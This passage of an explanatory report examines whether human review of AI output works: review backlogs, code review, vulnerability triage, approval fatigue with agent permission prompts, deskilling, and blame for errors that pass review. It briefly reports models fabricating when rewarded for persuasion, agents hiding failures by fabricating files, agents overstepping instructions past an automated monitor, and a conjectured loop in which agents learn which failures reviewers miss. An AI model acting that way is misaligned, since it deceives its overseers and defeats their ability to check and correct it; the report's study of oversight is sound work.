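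Later work supports the mechanism more strongly than it supports the size of the effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models that developers use to predict human preferences overvalue structure, length, jargon and vagueness. These models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 points higher on some tasks. It also describes experiments in which people gave higher ratings to assistants that validated them.

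*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour such as fabrication. The model behaved better and was more persuasive when researchers also took account of how it persuaded in the rewards, gave it explicit guidance on strategy and started from a better model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) found that training on persuasive examples made a model modestly better at changing attitudes, but that a further stage of training on preferences added nothing.

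### Will better tools solve this?

Citations, explanations and reasoning traces help a reviewer to some extent, if they make answers easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds.

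Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others, they did not, and in the remaining three, people did as well without the explanation. The split is suspiciously clean, given that Fok and Weld classified the results themselves. Most of the studies also involved older kinds of AI, but the pattern fits much of the newer evidence.

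By this standard, the most useful aid is a short quotation that states the answer, from a source the reviewer trusts. A calculation with visible inputs also makes checking easier, as does a test the reviewer can run, provided it tests the right thing. Pointing out contradictions may help too. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, although only three explanations in the study contained contradictions.

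One-sided justifications, ranked lists without evidence, and citations that only match the topic mostly make an answer more persuasive. So do summaries of the model's reasoning that the reviewer can't test. Arguments for and against an answer don't let the reviewer verify it, but they at least give the reviewer a reason to doubt it.

Even good aids can't help a reviewer check everything. A path drawn through a maze can prove that the maze has a way out, but if the path is wrong, the reviewer still doesn't know whether another one exists. A citation can confirm what a medical plan contains but won't reveal a test that the plan leaves out. And no quotation will settle whether a borderline comment is hateful.

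Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions, since an accurate account of how a model reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. That seems correct for a diagnosis but not for hiring, where the employer needs to know whether race affected a shortlist even if the names on it look fine. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) proposes checking faithfulness with a detector that follows the model's internal computation, because an LLM judging a trace can tell only whether the text plausibly supports the answer. Other tools use a second model to flag answers that are likely to be wrong.

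Chanda and colleagues suggest that tools should warn when a search finds little, distinguish passages that prove an answer from passages that are only on the same subject, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Their own study gives some reason to doubt that the required check would help, because physicians already had to rate every passage before they could revise. They also propose an experiment that their study couldn't run, which would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no passages.

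## What happens when models produce more than people can review?

A doctor who can check a citation in ten seconds must still do so for every draft. Part of the critics' systemic claim starts from the time this takes. Models have made drafts, code and reports very easy to produce, but people read no faster than before. An organisation that insists on human review must then either let work pile up or let reviewers spend so little time on each item that review becomes a formality.

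### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a clinic's model drafts 200 replies a day and a doctor takes three minutes to review each one, for a total of ten hours of work. In an eight-hour day with no patients and no breaks, the doctor reviews 160 drafts and leaves 40 unreviewed. After 20 working days the backlog is 800 drafts, or five full days of reviewing.

If the doctor has to clear the queue every day, eight hours of reviewing allows 2.4 minutes per draft for 200 drafts, 1.2 minutes for 400, and 29 seconds for 1,000. A 300-word draft takes more than a minute just to read, so somewhere above 400 drafts a day the doctor is approving text they haven't finished reading.

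If hurried reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, the number of missed errors grows faster than the number of drafts. Say a doctor reviews drafted replies, 10% of which are wrong, and catches a third of the errors on a day with 200 drafts but only a sixth on a day with 400. About 13 wrong replies go out on the 200-draft day and 33 on the 400-draft day, two and a half times as many for twice the volume.

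Delays also start before the reviewer runs out of hours. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where drafts arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average time from a draft's arrival to its approval is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of drafts the reviewer can handle in an hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. At three minutes each, *μ* is 20. If 16 drafts arrive per hour, the average is 15 minutes. At 19 per hour it is one hour, and at 19.8 it is five hours. A team that seems to be coping can therefore fall far behind after a small rise in output. A faster model raises *λ* and does nothing for *μ*.

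### Code review

Software development offers the most data, because programmers' tools record each step. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the shared code. AI now writes much of that code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

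The strain on reviewers predates the latest models. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a software analytics company, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. In more recent figures from Meta, reported in *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), changes per developer rose 51% over a year and the lines of code in each human-submitted change rose 106%. If both figures cover roughly the same changes, lines of code per developer about tripled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

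The broadest evidence comes from two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton. The November version of their paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that review time rose 49% at firms that adopted coding agents, and that formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%. In the October version, firms wrote about 30% more lines of code after adopting agents but did not complete significantly more tracked tasks.

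Volume may not be the cause of this apparent bottleneck. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) points out that pull requests at these firms did not get larger, while reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes to each one. This suggests that the drafts were worse and that reviewers were still reading them rather than approving everything. The data are observational, and some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which could explain part of the rise.

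Some evidence also suggests that review is turning into a formality. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests and reports that reviewers wrote nothing in 62% of approvals. Within the same projects, that share had risen 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat before then. Changes of more than 1,000 lines got a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones. These numbers are suggestive at best, because Reviewsaur sells a tool for making reviewers read, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

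In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found the opposite trend in pull requests by coding agents in public projects. In mid-2025, people merged more than half of these without human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. Programmers seem to have been careless with agents at first and then grown more careful.

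Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who looked at 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. They found less discussion on agents' pull requests than on human ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports more comments for four of the five agents it examined. Both report that agents' code gets merged faster.

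### Flaws that wait for a person

In security, the backlog is easier to measure. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's strongest models to search widely used software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Some of the software is open source, often maintained by a few volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source software, with these totals as of 2 November.

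| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

People had checked 17% of the findings. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step" and says that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it has so far lacked the capacity to report them.

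*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count of fixes by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. He found 4,866 flaws reported and awaiting a fix, and only 217 marked as fixed. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, compares the two counts and explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have repaired. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the models' findings grew by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed grew by only 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the comparison.

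Anthropic responded partly by shifting the checking to maintainers. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it offered free scans to projects that wanted them. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all its findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six described a minor one, and nine were still undecided. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that figure covers different findings and counts duplicates as valid. Stenberg's project now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of them from all sources. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some other maintainers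 asked Anthropic to slow down.

A backlog of unchecked software flaws does more harm than a backlog of unread draft replies. The flaws are already in software that people are using, and attackers can also use AI models to find them. A delayed reply may keep a patient waiting, but it can't mislead anyone before it is sent.

### Medicine and office work

Poor drafts make a queue worse even when the number of messages stays the same, because each message takes longer to handle. In the formula, they lower *μ*. Seegmiller and colleagues drew on 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians to measure how much editing drafts would need. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, and the AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician deleted this and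 asked whether she could be pregnant.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts help substantially only when the doctor edits less than about 30% of the text. At 75%, editing may take more time and energy than writing the reply from scratch. Training the models on how individual physicians write cut the editing by 26%. The researchers have not yet timed doctors at work, so it is unclear whether drafts lengthen or shorten the queue in practice. In the Indian surgeons' experiment, the edited drafts took about as long as writing from scratch.

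In offices, AI often saves time for one person and takes it from another. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe employees who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes on subjects they know little about. A specialist then spends hours correcting it. They say a report's writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now swapped. They also say that the pressure burns some reviewers out, and that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". The article draws on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so the percentages are impressions, not measurements.

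### Approval fatigue

Agents raise the number of reviews much further, because an agent may ask for permission before each command it runs on someone's computer. A programmer can face dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day. The resulting decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of its requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent instead presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected 39% of them.

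A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. Plans are also rarer than commands and more a matter of taste, so people have more to object to. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic needed to know how they responded to commands they should have refused.

It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, a much lower rate than the one third of flawed drafts that physicians caught in the experiment on patient messages. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may be a selection effect, since people who click without reading reach 50 requests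 sooner. The testers also worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at home.

An automated check, which uses a model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It also blocked most of the commands that the testers refused. The testers had refused just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

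Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. Its earlier, more cautious post reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. That post also called the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been carefully approving every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

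People often remove safeguards they find tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with every permission check bypassed.

Articles on this subject often repeat that Amazon considers human approval a failure. The claim comes from a June 2026 interview *The Register* did with Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security. Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". According to The Next Web's article on the interview, this idea goes back to his 2017 conference talk on the "normalization of deviance", in which people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. For example, a new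 nurse runs to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones the nurse stops running and eventually misses a real emergency.

The statement is an experienced engineer's judgement, supported by an analogy with hospitals, and the coverage cites no measurements from Amazon. It is also milder than the headlines, since Brandwine said that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in the argument, because customers can run far more agents if they don't have to approve every action. Even so, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents directly involved AI tools.

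### When many organisations use the same model

Review at one organisation can look adequate while reviewers at many others miss the same error. Suppose 100 hospitals use models to answer patients, and each model gives wrong advice on one common question in 50. One such error might be telling patients to fast for six hours before cataract surgery. If every hospital used a different model and the models' errors were independent, this error would appear at about two hospitals. If they all used the same model and it made this error, the error would appear at all 100. If reviewers caught a third of errors, about 67 of those hospitals would send the wrong advice to patients.

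On average, the hospitals make the same number of errors whether or not they share a model. But sharing one leads to correlated failure, in which a patient who asks a second hospital is likely to get the same wrong answer, and a doctor who checks what other hospitals advise will find apparent confirmation.

A shared error can at least be easier to find and fix. In this example, reviewers at about 33 hospitals would have corrected the same sentence. Anyone who compared their corrections would spot the fault quickly, and the model's developer could repair it everywhere at once. But somebody has to collect the corrections, and at least some reviewers have to be able to see the error. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, nobody saw two of the flaws.

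The evidence for correlated failure after human review is indirect, because an algorithm itself made the repeated rejections that Bommasani and colleagues found in hiring. Buying different models may help less than it seems to, because models can resemble each other more than they resemble people, as GPT-4 and Llama did in the tagging experiment.

Many software teams don't have even that much variety. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers a survey in which 47% of engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which had 377 respondents.

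### Is the backlog temporary?

Optimists reply that organisations are still adapting and that most output never needed a person to read it. Both points have some support. Programmers went from merging most agent-written code unchecked to reviewing it about as often as human-written code. Well-staffed companies have also sped up their patching. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

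The second point is probably stronger. Most of the commands that Claude Code's users approve are routine, and asking about all of them teaches people to approve without reading. If the clinic could safely send 120 of its 200 daily drafts unread, the doctor could keep spending three minutes on each of the other 80, which would take four hours. But it is hard to know which 120 are safe, and a draft wrongly included among them would lose the only check it would have had.

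A review backlog shrinks only when people can review work faster than it arrives. Using AI reviewers to achieve this has had disappointing results so far. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. They said that AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests than those who didn't. The bots took over the low-level checks, while the number of pull requests kept growing and some authors no longer read their own code before submitting it. The survey can't show cause and effect, since the developers with the longest queues may have been the most eager to try AI.

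The developers rated steps taken before a reviewer opens the pull request as the most helpful. KIberblick's own small flaw-finding project is an example of why that might work. KIberblick checks each finding and attaches a demonstration before sending it to the maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The checking limits how many flaws it can report, and Anthropic would face the same limit at a far larger scale. But checking first means that the people who decide how much to produce do that work themselves. An employee who can generate a 50-page report in half an hour has little reason to write a shorter one if a colleague will spend the afternoon correcting it.

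## What does reviewing do to the reviewer's skills and working life?

A specialist who spends every afternoon correcting generated reports has less time to write any. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this eventually makes the specialist worse at correcting them too ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Checking work takes expertise, which people keep by practising, and someone who only reviews a model's work stops practising.

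There is good evidence that reviewing takes expertise. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent errors than beginners. There is also good evidence that skills fade with disuse. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite research showing that mental skills decay faster than physical ones. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a landing approach by hand.

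It is less certain whether reviewing removes the practice. A reviewer who finds and fixes a fault in code is doing part of a programmer's job. The programmers in that experiment improved once they saw which of their solutions had failed, though a reviewer at work may never learn which errors they missed.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. Participants reported that organising ideas took less effort than without AI in 79% of examples, putting ideas together in 76%, and evaluating and checking in 55%. Their remaining effort had largely shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing the task to steering the AI.

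The shift from doing to checking seems to be common, even among people who still do more than review. But the survey measured how much effort people thought they made, not how well they could work without the AI. A task may feel easier because the AI supports the person's thinking or because the person thinks less. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more, although the survey can't show that confidence was the cause.

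### Taking the AI away

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, comes from colonoscopy and doesn't involve an LLM. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The study compared the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before and after the software was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

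*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients differed between the two periods, the paper did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and two other measures did not fall significantly. Age and sex don't seem to explain the drop, which remained after the researchers adjusted for them. One of the two other measures, the average number of adenomas per examination, still fell by about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the main measure, and only just missed statistical significance. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a large change. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal and not a demonstrated effect, which seems fair for a single before-and-after study.

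A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was no better or worse than their initial rate.

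The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. This fits the timing, because decades of skill are unlikely to disappear in three months, but a doctor who expects software to mark the growths could quickly get into the habit of looking less carefully.

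The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. The software had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it, and the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points. In both studies, the doctors still carried out the whole examination themselves, so they kept up more practice than someone who only reviews drafts.

Experiments with LLMs have mostly tested much shorter periods of use. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 667 people online to solve fraction problems. After three easy questions, about half of them worked through 11 problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the rest did the same problems alone. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. The GPT-5 group solved 71% of these, and the other group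 solved 77%. The GPT-5 group also skipped slightly more, but that difference could have been chance. The gap in problems solved was larger in an earlier run (57% and 74%), probably in part because its exclusion rules left weaker participants in the AI group.

How people used GPT-5 seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. The 61% of users who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have cared less, although they had done about as well on the opening questions.

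The experiment is better evidence of the harm from missed practice than of existing skills declining. People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, and the group without AI had just practised on 11 similar problems, which many people in the other group had not. Participants also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on right answers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some of the gains from AI lasted after people lost access to it, but its follow-up questions came straight away and were about the same task. Gan and Gan found no study that isolates the effect that matters most here, whether less practice leads people to miss more errors later.

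### Reviewers who never did the work

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that losing a skill (deskilling) is easier to notice and repair than never learning it, because a doctor's results drop below their earlier ones and resuming the practice can in principle restore the skill. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare with. *AI In Dental Education* calls a graduate "never skilled" if AI did the thinking so often during training that they never learned to reason independently.

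Many professions train people through work that models now take over. A junior lawyer drafts contracts that a senior one corrects, and a junior programmer writes code that a colleague reviews. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a trainee surgeon planning treatment for a complicated fracture. The trainee would normally interpret the images and propose a plan before a senior surgeon challenged it. If an AI system classifies the fracture and supplies the plan at once, the trainee may become very good at verifying an answer without learning to produce one. The trainee also lacks the years of cases that an experienced surgeon can test the AI's suggestion against.

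In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half of them had help from GPT-4o, but they did not finish significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, reports average scores of about 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

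Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. Two others had it write the code but then questioned it until they understood what it had written, and they averaged 86%. Two people are too few to prove much, but their approach is close to what a careful reviewer does, so reviewing may not necessarily prevent learning. A manager could not have told from the finished code alone which approach someone had taken.

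The effect can last for weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study of 120 people in which those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. A GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but students who had used it did 17% worse than the others on an exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the tutor designed to support students' own work partly avoided this harm.

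Not every study finds that AI assistance harms skills. In another experiment that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* covers, ChatGPT improved 117 people's essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but the study included only six doctors.

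Organisations could easily overlook gaps in their reviewers' skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people scored higher while using AI than they did on their own afterwards. A law firm that promotes juniors on the strength of AI-assisted drafts may likewise overestimate their ability. The consequences would also take years to appear. If a firm has 20 lawyers who learned by drafting, and each year it replaces one of them with someone who has only reviewed, its reviews may look sound for a long time, even though after ten years half of its reviewers will never have done the work they are checking. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee family doctors in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026). The trainees saw deskilling as a danger, though they expected AI to speed up their decisions, and said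 they had received no structured teaching about AI.

### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can arise without anyone intending it. Developers count a tired reviewer's approval as a success and train the next model on it. That model produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, so the next reviewer has even less reason to stop and think.

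Direct evidence supports parts of this loop. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and developers train models on people's ratings. Some evidence suggests that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing, although the best-known experiment, by Wen and colleagues, had serious flaws. No one has shown the whole loop operating in a real product, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as "potential".

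They also suggest that an agent might learn which failures a reviewer is unlikely to look for. In experiments, agents have hidden failures, for instance by fabricating files, but it is conjecture that they would learn to do so from reviewers' habits.

The loop also depends on how developers train future models. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use feedback from other models, and argue that we therefore can't count on people's feedback to correct the problem. But this shift should also weaken the loop, because a tired reviewer's approval would have less influence on training.

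### The working day

Reviewing can be easier than writing. The eye surgeons in India found writing from scratch the most demanding way to answer patients, and most of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed said AI saved them effort. Reviewers complain more often of boredom and a loss of ownership than of effort.

Mitchell and colleagues quote one software developer who finds the review loop "stultifying" and another who has to "babysit the outputs". These are individual accounts, and people who are content with their work may be less likely to write about it. Microsoft Research describes a worker who hands one step after another to AI and worries about becoming a "professional validator of robots' opinions". The phrase comes from Advait Sarkar, who also worked on the survey by Lee and colleagues.

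*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users to keep a diary during four days without LLMs. Their work suffered, and the diaries showed gaps in what they could do unaided. Yet doing the work themselves also led them to reclaim professional values. The study is very small, and the hard work may have felt refreshing because it lasted only four days.

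Reviewing LLM output involves some work that usage logs don't record. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students who also worked as researchers, 35 of whom used LLMs. Besides checking the output, they monitored their own thinking for signs of decline and managed what colleagues knew about their use. Usage logs also make a person who distrusts the tool look satisfied with it. Many of the students kept using LLMs because they feared falling behind others who used them.

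Time pressure makes careful review harder still. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 44 of the 319 people mentioned a lack of time for critical thinking. One was a sales representative who risked losing the job if they missed a daily quota, so they didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". Another 11 said checking wasn't their responsibility. One of them used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left another part of the team to verify and rewrite the output.

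### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and will fade as people get used to AI, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They add that AI is changing too fast for people to adapt, and that more and more users report trouble staying attentive.

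Their reply works better for agents than for drafts, because a doctor reading a drafted message is judging a document, much as someone using a search engine does. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with an LLM, but those people may only have been doing less at the time, without having become less capable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies goes against the deskilling worry. People have also already adapted in one respect, since programmers now review agents' code far more often than they did in mid-2025, but habits like this are easier to recover than skills.

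Others argue that some skills stop mattering. Teachers once objected to calculators, and few people now regret being slow at long division. Shen and Tamkin accept that programmers will have less need to remember the exact wording of commands. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the broader claim that better models will make human oversight obsolete. They say that perfect agents are unrealistic and that current rules still require oversight. Being slow at long division also does little harm only because calculators are so reliable that nobody has to check them. Losing a skill is most dangerous when a model is good enough that people stop practising but its output still needs checking.

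Gan and Gan's mathematical model shows how an organisation could deliberately end up in that position. In their numerical example, which uses invented figures, staff work alongside an automated checker. With a basic checker, they catch 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much better checker, they catch 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation no longer finds it worthwhile to pay for routine practice. Retraining eventually closes most of the gap. The organisation in the model foresees all this and bears the full cost of its errors. An organisation that could leave part of the harm to its customers would have even less reason to keep its reviewers in practice.

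## Who is responsible for an error that passed review?

The organisation in Gan and Gan's model bears the full consequences of its errors. A real organisation can often leave its customers with part of the harm and its reviewers with part of the blame. The critics' ethical claim is that the person who approved a wrong output is held responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent.

### The moral crumple zone

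In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a pattern in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot, which can't work without a speed reading, handed control to the pilots. The two in the cockpit were fairly junior and had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

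American news reports led with the pilots' confusion. Further down, they mentioned that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model, though not yet on this plane. Certification rules also shifted blame toward the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

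Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that people judged those mistakes separately from the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. The paper is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it. A reviewer of LLM output is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because the error was on the screen when the reviewer approved it.

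### Forty approvals before lunch

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually blamed someone for a harm only if the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had control over it. A reviewer's control depends largely on having time to check and authority to refuse. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success* summarises similar requirements from the legal writer Jerry Lawson, who adds that reviewers can't rush through "forty decisions before lunch".

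Suppose a model drafts 40 letters for a benefits office, each telling someone whether they will receive a payment. The office gives the letters to a reviewer at nine o'clock and wants them approved by one o'clock. Reading a letter takes two minutes, and checking it against the claimant's file takes another 20.

- *Knowledge.* The reviewer knows that the model makes mistakes, but a letter doesn't reveal which page of the file the model overlooked.
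- *Control.* The reviewer can hold back a letter, but can't change the model, the number of letters or the deadline.
- *Time.* Reading all 40 letters takes 80 minutes. The other 160 minutes are enough to check eight files.
- *Authority.* The reviewer may reject any letter. But they must then write a new one themselves, and the office ranks its staff by how many letters they clear.

If four of the letters contain errors that only the file would reveal, and the reviewer checks eight files at random, about three wrong letters will go out on an average morning, however hard the reviewer works. It would be unfair to blame the reviewer for any one of those three, although whoever decided on 40 letters could have predicted this result.

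The reviewer may still be to blame for staying quiet. If every approval states that a person has checked the file, the reviewer knows that 32 of those statements are false and could tell a manager in a minute. How much blame they deserve for not doing so depends on how the office treats people who speak up.

### The lawyers who didn't check

eDiscovery Today treats 1,812 court cases involving AI errors as examples of a "scapegoat in the loop". The best-known of them doesn't fit that description.

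In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger suing an airline was represented by Steven Schwartz, who used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca signed the filing and was in effect its reviewer. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) found that LoDuca had read the document for style and looked up none of the cases. "I was basically looking for a flow," LoDuca testified. He had trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

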